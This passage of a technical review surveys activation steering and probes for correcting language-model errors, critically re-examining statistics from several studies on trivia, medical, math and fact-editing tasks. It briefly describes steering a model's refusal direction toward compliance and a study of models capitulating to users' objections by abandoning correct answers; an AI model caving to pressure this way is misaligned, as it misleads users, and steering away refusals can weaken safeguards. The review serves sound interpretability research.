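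Park and colleagues estimate intervening directions by multiplying the measuring ones by the inverse covariance matrix of the word vectors. (This matrix is not Σ, which describes activations.) In LLaMA-2, adding the resulting gender vector after "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen" and barely affected capitalization. The forum post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes some of their supporting evidence, arguing that the perpendicular directions they report between unrelated concepts appear almost everywhere, even where they shouldn't. This objection weakens the case for their way of estimating the directions, but not the distinction between measuring and intervening directions.

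In a later paper, *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) call adding a probe's weights to an activation a "basic type mismatch". The mismatch matters when units change. If x₂ in the example above is recorded in units a tenth as large, its values become ten times larger and the probe's weight on it shrinks from −1 to −0.1, so the probe's predictions stay the same. But adding the new weights lowers x₂ by only 0.1 of the new units, or 0.01 of the old ones, while adding the old weights lowered it by 1. The mean difference avoids this problem because it scales with the activations.

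Their remedy, dual steering, moves the probability-weighted average of the word vectors along the probe's weights w, rather than adding w to the activation, and then finds the activation that produces this new average. They prove that, among all activations with the same probe reading, this one changes the output distribution least (provided a minimum exists). In one test on Gemma-3-4B, they tried to change verbs such as "maintain" into "maintains". Partway through the change, ordinary steering gave much of the probability to unrelated words such as "to", while dual steering moved it directly between the verb forms. However, the theory covers only the final step of the model, and most steering takes place in earlier layers.

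Defenders of steering can reply that mean-difference directions often have the intended effect. Park, Nief and colleagues found that adding a mean difference often kept the probability on the relevant pairs of words, though it could change the ranking of other words. Liu used a mean-difference vector to change how a model refuses requests. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) argues that steering doesn't need perfect linearity, only places in the network where adding a vector has predictable effects.

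The mean difference is a good answer to the geometric problem, but it includes everything that differs on average between the two classes. Suppose 80% of the wrong answers in a training set concern obscure people, against 30% of the right ones. The mean difference then includes half of the average difference between obscure and famous people. Steering toward "right" would give the later layers a representation more like that of a famous person, which might well lead to a more confident guess. Carefully matching the examples can remove this confound, but the remaining problems would still apply.

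### Signals that do not affect the answer

Belinkov warns that a model may not use the information a probe detects. For example, suppose the later layers depend on an activation h only through Mh, where M is a matrix. If Mv = 0, then M(h + αv) = Mh for every α, so adding a multiple of v to the activation does not change the output, however well v separates the classes.

Redundancy can have the same effect. Suppose activations at three token positions each contain a copy of c, and a later layer adds the copies and uses the sign of the sum. If all three are −1, changing one to +1 moves the sum from −3 to −1, so the answer stays wrong even though a probe on the changed copy would read the correct value.

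*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports that in Gemma-2-2B, a trained probe had over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect on the probability of the target answer. To predict where steering would work, Billa used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate activation and checks which token ranks highest. On short prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", the lens found no right answers in layers 0–15, and its accuracy rose sharply in layers 18–24. A small nonlinear network trained on the same activations could often recover the answers in much earlier layers.

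Billa uses these two measurements to predict which concepts can be steered. If even the nonlinear network can't recover a concept at some layer, no steering at that layer should work. If the network recovers it but the logit lens doesn't, adding a mean difference should fail, though a nonlinear method might succeed. If the logit lens recovers the concept, adding a mean difference should be enough.

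Across 24 two-valued concepts and five models, the lens's best accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86–0.91 with the largest steering effect. Steering toward a continent raised the target's probability by 0.77 in Llama-8B, whereas steering on concepts related to odd and even numbers typically changed it by less than 0.01. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that scored near zero on both measures. Without them, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but stayed at 0.84 or more in the larger ones.

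Liu overstates Billa's work by citing it as showing that some concepts are "provably" out of reach of any linear intervention. Billa supports the predictions with correlations and an approximation, C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d), where C is the output step and d is the added vector. The approximation ignores the layers between the point where d is added and the output, so it is most plausible when d is added near the end of the network. If d is added earlier, a later layer could change its effect so that it favors a relevant token even though it initially favored none.

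Billa's measurements are discouraging for correcting factual errors in particular. On prompts that Gemma answered wrongly, the right token ranked first in the lens's output at its best layer in only 0–17% of cases, and in under 1% for geography. Low rates are partly to be expected, because the lens's output comes close to the model's actual output in the last layers, and a right answer that ranks second doesn't count. But the measurements suggest that the concepts easiest to steer are mostly those the model already gets right.

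### Directions shared with other computation

Adding αv to an activation changes its value along any other unit direction u by α(u·v), which is zero only if u and v are perpendicular. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in a two-dimensional space, where they can't all be perpendicular to one another. Even if their lines are spread as evenly as possible, 60° apart, moving the activation by one unit along one direction shifts it by half a unit along each of the others. An activation with 4,096 components can have at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and language models probably represent many more concepts than that.

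Liu measured such an overlap for overthinking, his term for when a model answers a medical question correctly in at least 60% of sampled attempts but sometimes reasons its way to a wrong answer. For each kind of failure, he subtracted the mean activation of failed answers from that of correct ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 88% of each resulting direction lay along a common direction separating right from wrong answers. Much of this overlap comes from how he built the directions, since randomly relabeled failures still gave about 63%. The direction for refusing requests had almost no overlap (0.1%), and steering with it worked, while none of 29 attempts to correct overthinking gave a reliable gain. Two cases are too few to establish that overlap predicts whether steering will work.

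Removing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. This is stronger evidence than the overlap alone that the model uses the shared direction. Liu points out that correct reasoning might depend on the overthinking direction itself, not just on a direction that overlaps with it. Either way, pushing along the overthinking direction to correct errors disturbs computation that right answers need.

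### Activations outside the usual range

During training, the later layers of a model receive only activations that earlier layers produce from text. Moving activations far along a direction can make them unlike any of these, and training does not ensure that the later layers will respond sensibly.

Part of the damage comes from weakening the activation's original content. Most current models rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer processes it. If h has length 10 and the operator adds a perpendicular vector of length 30, the sum has length √(100 + 900) ≈ 31.6, so rescaling leaves the original content at 32% of its former strength. Typical pushes are far smaller. Liu's were about 17% of the activation's length at one common setting, which weakens the original content by only 1–2% if the push is perpendicular. A single push of that size is therefore more likely to cause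 trouble through its direction than its length, although the weakening may add up if the push is repeated at many layers and tokens.

Several studies cited in *MetaSteer* (2026) suggest that some concepts lie on curves, and for these the direction is a particular concern. Suppose a model places the months on a circle, with January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1) and July at (−1, 0). No single vector can move every month six months ahead. Adding (−2, 0) moves January exactly to July, but adding it to April gives (−2, 1), which is more than twice as far from the center as any month.

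Liu also cites a proof by Mishra and colleagues (2026) that steered activations leave the set that prompts can produce. This alone is a weak objection because there are only countably many possible prompts, so almost any change to an activation would leave the set. How differently the later layers behave at the new point matters more. The probe is a poor measure of this difference. Park, Nief and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees a probe still measures the concept away from its training examples.

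### One bit is not an answer

A true-or-false reading can also contain too little information to identify the correct answer, whatever the geometry. It supplies at most one bit, which is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. But suppose 200 birth years are equally plausible for Ada Lovelace. Identifying the right one takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, and learning that 1816 is wrong supplies only log₂(200/199) ≈ 0.007 bits. Even if 1816 had started with a probability of one half, so that rejecting it supplied a full bit, 199 years would remain.

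The probe's direction w consists of thousands of numbers, but they are the same for every question. The operator adds the same w to correct Lovelace's birth year (1815) as to correct Charles Darwin's (1809), so w can't specify either year. Adding a fixed vector is also reversible, because subtracting αw restores h. The steered activation therefore contains exactly as much information about the right answer as the original did.

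Steering might still help when the model represents the true year but doesn't state it, because a general push toward truth could lead the later layers to use that information. If the model has stored the wrong year, steering would have to strengthen a weaker trace of the true one, which the model may not have.

An operator can get more information from a true-or-false probe by asking more questions. Eight readings are enough to pick one year out of 256 if the operator starts with a statement such as "Ada Lovelace was born before 1850" and halves the range each time. If each reading is right 90% of the time and the mistakes are independent, all eight are right only 43% of the time. If the model has stored 1816 instead of the correct year, 1815, even consistent readings lead to 1816.

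The operator can also put the answer into the vector by building it from examples chosen for that answer. Billa steered prompts about London toward "Paris", and Gemma-2-2B completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Correcting Lovelace's birth year this way would require a vector for 1815, so the operator would already have to know the year.

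## Steering activations toward the right answer

Steering replaces an activation h with h′ = h + αv while the model runs. The experimenter chooses the direction v, the layer, the token positions and the strength α, so an experiment that fails with one set of choices might succeed with another.

Most researchers set v to the difference between the mean activations for right and wrong answers, though some use the probe's weights. They usually steer at the layer where the probe scores best. Some push only at the last token of the prompt, just before the model picks the first word of its answer, while others push at every token the model writes. The strength of the push also needs a unit, such as the standard deviation of activations along v. If v has length 1 and that standard deviation is 2, a push of three standard deviations moves h by 6.

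The same studies also use projection and patching. Projection rescales what the activation already contains along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ

Here ŵ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1. If the component h·ŵ is 5, then α = 1 changes it to 0, α = 2 to −5, and α = 8 to −35. Patching replaces h with an activation h* from another run, or blends the two: h′ = (1 − α)h + αh*.

All of these interventions can make right answers wrong as well as correct wrong ones, so a fair test runs the same questions with and without the intervention. If the intervention corrects c answers out of n questions and breaks b, accuracy changes by (c − b)/n. McNemar's test compares c − b with the difference expected by chance. If every changed answer were equally likely to go either way, c − b would vary around zero with a standard deviation of √(c + b). For example, 60 corrections and 40 new errors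 give a difference of 20, two standard deviations from zero.

### Early successes

Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA models a list of statements labeled TRUE or FALSE, followed by one unlabeled statement. Adding a truth direction to the activations at the end of the unlabeled statement pushed the models toward labeling false statements TRUE, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Directions computed from mean differences changed the labels more than directions taken from logistic regression weights, as expected from the geometry of filters and patterns. But the models only had to choose between two labels for a statement already in the prompt.

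Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) went further in *Inference-Time Intervention*, where the model had to write the answer. They trained a probe on every attention head, one of many units that work in parallel in each attention layer. They then shifted the outputs of the few dozen heads with the most accurate probes at every new token. They tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The truthfulness of Alpaca, a LLaMA model trained to follow instructions, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. On ordinary fact questions, the gains were only a few percentage points.

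The difference makes sense if errors on TruthfulQA share a cause. A model that repeats a popular myth was often trained on the refutation too, so one general shift away from popular-sounding claims can correct many answers. Wrong birth years don't share a cause. Even on TruthfulQA, the gains depend on the method. Liu steered Llama-3.1-8B at a single layer on 417 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark and gained between 0.3 and 3.1 points, but none of these gains was statistically significant.

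### Zero corrections on trivia questions

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested steering on 500 ordinary fact questions from TriviaQA. They used seven models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference of means and added it once, at the last token of the prompt and the layer where the probe did best. They tried strengths of one, two and three standard deviations in both directions. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model, strength and direction.

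A correction rate of exactly zero is suspicious. The seven models gave about 2,500 wrong answers, so testing six steering strengths on each makes about 15,000 attempts. If steering changed the answers at all, a few should have become correct by chance, since models are often undecided between two candidates. A low but nonzero rate would be plausible, because the smallest models answered only about one question in ten correctly. Most of their errors were surely due to missing facts, which steering along a direction cannot supply.

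The rate also stayed at zero when the models sampled their answers at random instead of always taking the most likely token, although sampling alone should correct some wrong answers. Either the steering was too weak to matter and the scoring missed these chance corrections, or something in the code did not work as intended. The paper does not report how many answers changed, nor does it include a control in which the same code steers a behavior known to respond to steering.

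Roy and colleagues acknowledge that a single push at one layer and one position may have been badly calibrated, and that pushes at several positions or layers might work. They also tried the final layer, with the same result. Their probes were weak, with best AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73. The experiment therefore gives little reason to believe that one push along a weak probe's direction corrects facts, but it doesn't rule out steering in general.

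### Corrections offset by new errors

Liu's study of medical exam questions is more informative because it counts the correct answers that steering made wrong. It tests 29 ways of steering Llama-3.1-8B on 1,273 questions. These include mean differences for each kind of failure, probe weights, steering at up to five layers at once, vectors computed from the end of the prompt, and combinations of up to five directions. Changes in accuracy ranged from −12.1 to +1.8 points. None of the gains was statistically significant, but seven of the losses were, before any correction for the number of tests.

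Steering could correct some answers and break about as many others, leaving a net change near zero. The table shows both counts for several of Liu's interventions. Those in the first two rows are calculated from his percentages.

| Intervention | Questions | Corrected | Broken | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a vector for the kind of failure | 1,273 | about 142 | about 144 | −0.2 |
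| Adding the common right-minus-wrong direction | 1,273 | about 125 | about 279 | −12.1 |
| Erasing the overthinking direction | 1,273 | 131 | 177 | −3.6 |
| Adding a fixed vector, smaller test | 300 | 39 | 63 | −8.0 |
| Applying a small trained network | 1,273 | 140 | 104 | +2.8 |

The vector in the first row corrected 32% of the wrong answers and made 17% of the right answers wrong. The model had almost twice as many right answers as wrong ones, so the two effects canceled. Some of the changes would have happened without steering, because Liu's models chose tokens with a little randomness. Unsteered accuracy varied between 64.0% and 67.4% from one run to another.

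Before steering, the model answered 180 of the 300 test questions correctly. Steering made 63 of those answers wrong (35% side damage) and corrected 39 others. This net loss of 24 correct answers is about 2.4 standard deviations from zero, so steering probably did harm here. Using the probe to choose when to steer removed most of the harm but gave no reliable gain.

These tests cannot exclude small benefits. For the vector in the first row, the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.8 to +2.4 points. Liu estimates that each test had only about a 20% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.5 points, and argues that the 29 results together put the probability of such a gain below 10⁻¹⁵. That figure is hard to accept, because even if the tests were independent, all 29 would miss significance with a probability of 0.8²⁹, or about 0.15%. The tests are also far from independent, since they share the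 same questions and many of their vectors are closely related. Still, the study makes a large benefit from these methods unlikely.

Liu also gives conflicting figures for how well his probe detects overthinking. The abstract gives a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on the two classes) of 71.6%, but the body of the paper calls 71.6% plain accuracy and gives 62.3% as the balanced figure. The body must be right, since the probe recognized 34% of the overthinking cases and 90% of the others, which average to 62%. Always guessing "not overthinking" would give a plain accuracy of 66.7%. A probe this weak is a poor test of whether detecting an error helps correct it, but Liu also steered with a stronger one, which distinguished overthinking from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy. Steering with that probe gained 1.5 points at one strength, which could easily be chance, and lost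 3.8 points at twice that strength.

### Erasing a direction and steering refusals

Liu erased the overthinking direction by projection with α = 1 at a middle layer. To check whether the damage came from this particular direction, he also erased ten random directions on 300 of the questions. These changed accuracy by between −2.0 and +3.3 points, while erasing the overthinking direction lowered it by 3.9. With only ten comparisons, however, any direction would rank last by chance one time in eleven. A variant that accounted for the covariance of the activations lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points, which was not significant. Liu attributes the damage in the abstract to LEACE, an established method of concept erasure, but says in a footnote that he used simpler projections and did not test the full method. There is fairly good evidence that erasure does harm, but less that the harm is specific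 to this direction.

To check that his code worked, Liu used it to steer refusals. He computed a direction from 20 harmless prompts that the model always answered and 20 harmful ones that it always refused, then tested it on 50 borderline prompts. Without steering, the model refused four. Pushing toward refusal raised this to nine at the best setting, while pushing toward compliance changed almost nothing. Seven prompts drew more refusals when he pushed toward refusal than when he pushed toward compliance, and none showed the reverse. If the direction made no difference, the probability of this would be (1/2)⁷, or 0.8%.

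This control, which the trivia experiment lacked, shows that the pushes could change the model's behavior in the intended direction. But the effect was small, and Liu obtained it with strengths of 2 to 6 in late layers, while he mostly steered the medical answers with strengths of 0.5 to 3 in middle layers. The control therefore doesn't prove that the medical pushes were strong enough. Better evidence is that a large share of the medical answers changed, between 38% and 56% in the three settings he examined in detail.

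The only internal intervention that helped was a small neural network trained to move the activations of overthinking answers toward the average of correct ones. Unlike a fixed vector, the network can push each activation in a different direction. It raised accuracy by 2.8 points (p = 0.025) in one test, which nobody seems to have repeated. Asking the model each question ten times and taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 7.4 points without a probe, but used ten times the compute.

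### Mathematical reasoning

A much stronger probe did not lead to better steering in Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their subject was step-by-step solutions to math problems. On Qwen2.5-3B, a probe at the last token of a solution predicted whether the final answer was wrong with an AUROC of about 0.95. The researchers then used projection to subtract the probe's direction while the model wrote, with strengths from 0.5 to 8. Accuracy was as follows, in percent:

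| Strength α | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 53 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 60 |
| 1 | 55 | 61 |
| 2 | 55 | 62 |
| 5 | 56 | 60 |
| 8 | 47 | 64 |

The strongest setting reverses the sign of the component along the probe's direction and makes its magnitude seven times as large. This had opposite effects on the two models. The smaller gains show no clear relation to strength and may well be noise.

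Yuan and colleagues next took problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and patched activations from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. For the 3B model, full replacement lowered accuracy from 65% to 35%, and an even blend lowered it to zero. They conclude that the error signal is diagnostic rather than causal. But patching replaces everything in the activation, including information about which word comes next and which number the model is working on. The even blend did worse than full replacement even though it kept more of the original activation, which suggests that the blended activations were unlike any the later layers had processed in training. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether the error direction itself affects the answer.

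The paper's table contains an exception to its claim that every intervention failed. On these problems, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model from 33% to 47%. All the percentages for this model match fractions of 15, so the improvement was probably from five problems to seven. That is too few problems to show that the intervention worked or to conclude firmly that it failed.

The high probe score may overstate how well the probe distinguishes right solutions from wrong ones. When the researchers compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem, the average scores for Qwen2.5-3B differed by only 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. Much of the remaining signal probably reflects which problems are hard. Some of it may come from solutions that reached the 512-token limit before giving an answer.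 Qwen2.5-72B got only 33% right in this study, against 62% for the 7B version, which is implausible as a measure of mathematical ability. Steering away from "this problem is hard" or "this solution is unfinished" probably wouldn't fix the mathematics.

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, avoided several of these problems by training a tiny model, with 3 million parameters, on a single arithmetic game. The model has to combine six given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, it can reach 425 by multiplying 10 by 50 and subtracting 75. If a step leaves the target out of reach, the model has to go back. A program can label every intermediate state exactly, according to whether the target is still within reach.

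Probes predicted whether the final answer was correct, with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the solution. The researchers steered along probe weights, mean differences, and vectors optimized directly to make correct final answers more likely. The optimized vectors don't depend on a probe, so if they had worked where the probe weights failed, the problem would have been the choice of direction.

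None of the steering vectors gave a consistent gain. In one comparison on 256 problems, the mean difference corrected five wrong answers and broke four correct ones, and the optimized vector corrected five and broke three. Probe weights applied to all 22 attention heads corrected three and broke seven. Steering at more points in the solution changed more answers, mostly for the worse. These counts are too small to rule out a benefit of one or two percentage points. Still, the failure of the optimized vectors suggests that the problem is using a fixed vector at all, since it shifts activations in the same direction regardless of which step a problem requires.

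### Probe scores and output confidence

The probability that a model assigns to its own answer is a natural baseline for a probe because it takes almost no extra computation. Results differ across studies on which detects errors better. The table gives AUROCs for probes, scores computed from token probabilities, and the confidence that the model outputs when prompted for it.

| Study | Task | Model | Probe | Token probabilities | Stated confidence |
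|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | Trivia | Pythia-1.4B | 0.726 | 0.749 | – |
| Roy and colleagues | Trivia | Pythia-6.9B | 0.660 | 0.761 | – |
| Roy and colleagues | Trivia | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.671 | 0.752 | – |
| Liu | Medical exam | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.610 | 0.569 | 0.635 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Math | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.953 | 0.676 | 0.674 |

On trivia, token probabilities beat the probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters, and the probe was slightly ahead in the two smaller ones. The paper's text puts the lead of token probabilities at 0.157 for Pythia-6.9B and 0.087 for Qwen2.5-7B, but the AUROCs in its table give leads of 0.101 and 0.081.

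Orgad and colleagues, by contrast, found their probes ahead on questions from the same dataset. The position of the probe probably explains much of the difference. Orgad and colleagues probed the answer tokens, whereas Roy and colleagues probed the end of the prompt and the first few tokens of the response, regardless of where the answer was. Roy and colleagues also had only 500 questions for both training and testing.

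They argue that probes retain one advantage, because a probe can give a warning before the model has written anything. But the same computation also produces the model's probabilities for the first answer token, so these are available just as early. The study compared its probes only with scores averaged over the whole response, so it doesn't show that an early warning requires a probe.

The probe's lead is large in math. A solution contains hundreds of routine tokens, so their average probability is a poor indicator of whether one step went wrong. An output-based method that uses more compute, generating five solutions and checking whether they agree, reached 0.823. Some of the remaining gap may come from hard problems and unfinished solutions, as discussed above. On medical questions, the probe beat five alternatives that use little compute, but it did not beat the model's stated confidence.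 However, asking the model for its confidence required a different prompt, which lowered accuracy by 5.7 points.

If a probe's direction mostly reflects how confident the model is, steering activations along it may change the model's confidence without changing which answer it ranks highest.

### A direction that changed behavior

The best case for a link between detection and control comes from Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*. They studied how models respond when a user objects to a correct trivia answer with a reply such as "I don't think that's right." Models often switch to a wrong answer. The researchers looked for a direction in the model's activations that separates cases where it switches from cases where it keeps its answer.

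They built the direction by comparing occasions within the same question, so the difficulty of the question could not produce the difference. They also fixed a requirement in advance: the direction had to reach an AUROC of at least 0.70 on questions left out of its construction, as well as beat a control with shuffled labels. Of eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, only the three largest passed. The researchers then erased the direction at every layer in three of the models and measured how often each one abandoned a right answer:

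| Model | AUROC | Change in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the best probe score, erasure cut the rate of harmful reversals from 17.8% to 13.0%, preventing about a quarter of them. Aamir and Bin Adil infer that a probe's quality predicts whether its direction affects behavior. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three models. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes −4.8, the change in the 7B model, so the results don't show that the direction matters less in the smaller model. A spending limit prevented the natural fourth test, on a 14-billion-parameter model with an AUROC of 0.720.

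A high probe score isn't enough for steering to work, since steering failed in arithmetic despite AUROCs around 0.95. But those scores came from comparing solutions to different problems. On solutions to the same problem, the math probe probably scored about 0.65, well below the capitulation probe's 0.778. Scores from within the same question may therefore be a better guide to whether steering can work, though they are still imperfect. The capitulation study compared occasions on which the user phrased the objection differently, so the direction may partly encode the phrasing.

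The success also involved an easier kind of correction, because the model had already given the right answer and erasure only made it less likely to change that answer. The test counted only questions that the model had answered correctly at first, so it can't show whether erasure also made the model less likely to accept valid corrections. This could be a drawback, because when Qwen2.5-7B started with a wrong answer and the user objected, it switched to the right one 19.4% of the time.

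For ordinary concepts, too, the best method for detection isn't necessarily the best for steering. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tests how well methods detect a concept in text and how well they make a model include it in its responses. According to Liu's summary of the results on Gemma-2 models, differences of means were best at detection, but asking for the concept in the prompt steered the models better than any method that changed their activations. The benchmark doesn't test factual accuracy, and prompting can't always correct factual errors, because whoever writes the prompt may not know the right answer.

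### Directions built from the right answer

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) reports far larger gains. For each question, the researchers first prompt the model to reason step by step and save the activation at every token of the reasoning. They then prompt it for the answer alone, patch the saved activations, one at a time, into the last token of this second prompt, and let the model answer. They label an activation "recovering" if the resulting answer is right and "failed" otherwise.

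On average, 17% of the activations were recovering in Llama-3.1-8B and 28% in Qwen2.5-7B. Linear probes distinguished recovering from failed activations on new questions, with mean AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.80. These labels suit steering better than the usual ones because they record the effect of inserting an activation, rather than whether the model's own answer was right.

For each question, the researchers then computed the mean of its recovering activations, c⁺, and of its failed ones, c⁻, and formed the direction

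d = c⁺ − 0.5c⁻

They turned the last activation of the direct prompt until it pointed along d, without changing its length, and let the model answer. The results, averaged over 25 tasks and given in percent, were:

| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46 | 52 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 69 | 77 |
| Direction for each question | 85 | 86 |
| One average direction for each task | 46 | 50 |
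| Mean of the failed activations | 9 | 16 |

In one arithmetic example, the model answered −40 when asked directly and 80 when it reasoned step by step. Steered with the new direction, it wrote four short lines and reached the right answer, 48. So the direction does not always just insert the final answer. The steered models wrote 19 tokens per question on average, about a tenth of what they wrote when reasoning step by step.

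The procedure needs the right answer, so its accuracy figures do not show that it is a usable correction method. The researchers identify recovering activations by checking each patched answer against the reference, then average those activations and test the result on the same question where each had already succeeded. Without the reference, an operator could not tell which activations to include in c⁺. Averaging the directions across a task would give an operator a direction to reuse on new questions, but when the researchers did this, the entire gain disappeared.

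The low share of recovering activations also fits the math study, where the average patch lowers accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B answers 46% of the questions correctly without a patch, but only 17% of the patches lead to a right answer. The gains come from selecting the patches that work.

The experiment shows that a single activation can contain enough information for a model to reach the right answer in a few steps, often when its own reasoning ends in a wrong one. Mehrafarin and Konstas propose training a model to predict the direction from the question alone, but leave this for future work. Such a predictor would have to learn much of what makes the answer right. If it succeeded on new questions, that would be the first real evidence that the method corrects errors.

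### Facts, reasoning and model size

Yuan and colleagues argue that reasoning errors differ fundamentally from factual errors, so tools that work on stored facts, including inference-time intervention, should not be expected to improve reasoning. Their argument has some merit. To recall a name, a model only has to favor the right first token and continue sensibly, so a single well-chosen change to its activations could be enough. A ten-step solution requires the right move at every step, and a fixed change can disrupt steps that would otherwise have gone well. When Liu steered only the first half of each medical answer, accuracy fell by 11 points, compared with 7 when he steered the whole answer or only the second half.

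How well steering worked seems to depend more on what the operator knew about the right answer than on whether the task was recall or reasoning. Steering corrected none of the trivia answers, and inference-time intervention gave only small gains on ordinary fact questions. Ruscio and Thompson found that most full answers remained wrong even with a direction chosen for the right answer. The largest gains came on reasoning tasks, with directions built for each question.

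Before steering, none of the trivia and medical experiments separated questions the model got wrong despite knowing the answer from questions where it lacked the fact. The first kind is the most promising for steering and remains largely untested. A better experiment would first use a probe to find questions where the right answer ranks first among the candidates but the model outputs another. It would then steer the model only on those questions, using a direction computed from other questions, and count the errors that steering corrects and introduces.

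Larger models would also be a fairer test, because they have learned more facts and probably have more unexpressed knowledge for steering to bring out. But none of these 2026 studies steered a model with more than about 8 billion parameters. Yuan and colleagues trained a probe on a 72-billion-parameter model, where it reached an AUROC of 0.977, but they tried their interventions only on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions.

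## Writing a specific fact into activations

Some methods avoid the one-bit limit of a truth probe by taking the new fact as an input. For example, the operator specifies that Ada Lovelace was born in 1815, and the method converts this into a change to the model's activations. In principle, such a method can also correct stored errors and supply missing facts, because the right answer doesn't have to come from the model.

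### Turning a sentence into a vector

REMEDI, an early method of this kind, builds a vector for each fact from a sentence that states it. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, developed it mainly on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

Suppose a prompt begins "To cross London Bridge, one should travel to", and the operator wants the model to place the bridge in Arizona, where there is in fact another London Bridge. The model first reads the sentence "London Bridge is located in Arizona". REMEDI averages the activations of the words after the name, which gives a vector h_attr for the attribute. A learned matrix W and a learned constant vector b convert this average into an edit vector:

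d = W h_attr + b

The model then processes the actual prompt. At one chosen layer, REMEDI adds d to the activation of the last token of "London Bridge", replacing h_entity with

z = h_entity + d

The later layers continue from z without further intervention. Like other steering, the edit lasts only for that run.

The same W and b serve every fact. Hernandez and colleagues considered fitting them as a probe, by training them to predict whether an entity has an attribute, but a model may not use the information that a probe detects. They instead fitted W and b to change the output, using 5,000 examples for each task. The training objective has three parts:

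L = −log p(new answer) + λ₁ log p(old answer) + λ₂ D

The first term falls as the new answer becomes more likely, and the second as the old one becomes less likely. D measures how much the edit changes the model's predictions for the words between the name and the answer. Penalizing D discourages edits that make the model repeat the new answer everywhere.

### What the edits achieved

In one experiment, Hernandez and colleagues tested the edit on real errors by GPT-J. They gave the model a sentence from a person's biography and asked for the person's occupation, counting the answer as right if the correct occupation ranked first among 28. GPT-J's answers often did not reflect the sentence. When the sentence said that Emily specializes in pediatric trauma and limb reconstruction, the model's answer was "physical therapist" before the edit and "surgeon" after it. Across 5,000 people, the edit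 raised accuracy from 55% to 71%.

REMEDI built these vectors from the biographical sentences, so nobody had to supply each person's occupation. But the researchers had fitted W and b to the correct occupations of 5,000 other people, so the editor may have learned which sentences go with which occupations, as an ordinary classifier would. Consistent with this, the edited model was 66% accurate even when the biography was missing from the prompt, compared with 5% for the unedited model. The paper doesn't compare the edit with a classifier trained on the same examples. In Llama-2-13B, which already used the biographies better, the edit raised accuracy only from 71% to 72%.

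The other main experiment replaced learned facts with invented ones from a dataset called CounterFact, for example, that the soccer player Megan Rapinoe plays tennis. An edit succeeded if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on a reworded prompt. REMEDI succeeded in 98.2% of cases, while stating the new fact at the start of the prompt succeeded in 80.2%. This test is lenient because an edit can succeed even if the new answer ranks below many others.

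REMEDI never changed answers about similar entities, because the operator adds the vector only where the edited entity appears. The weight-editing method ROME changed such answers about 21% of the time. Outside an experiment, REMEDI would need a reliable way to recognize where the edited entity appears.

Other facts about the edited entity were more likely to change. When the researchers edited GPT-J's representation of the mathematician Leonhard Euler to encode that he worked in opera, the model also moved his birthplace to Venice. When they encoded that the sitcom *My Name Is Earl* ran on CBS, the model dated it to 1972–73. The edit vectors were often longer than the activations they modified, and the edited activations were sometimes more than twice their original length. Changes this large could easily disturb other information, although REMEDI's training selects for vectors that later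 layers respond to as intended.

Some changes to related facts are desirable, because a repair has to carry over to the fact's consequences. In another test, Hernandez and colleagues added new properties to common nouns, for example that olives are made of metal. The probability of properties that tend to accompany the new one, such as being shiny, rose by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 0.2 for random properties. But the edit in Euler's case also spread to his birthplace, which didn't depend on his profession.

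In 816 of the 5,000 CounterFact test cases, the unedited GPT-J ranked a false answer above the true one. The researchers wrote invented facts into these cases too. Writing in the true answers and checking their consequences would have shown whether REMEDI can correct the model's real errors.

### The same vector as a probe

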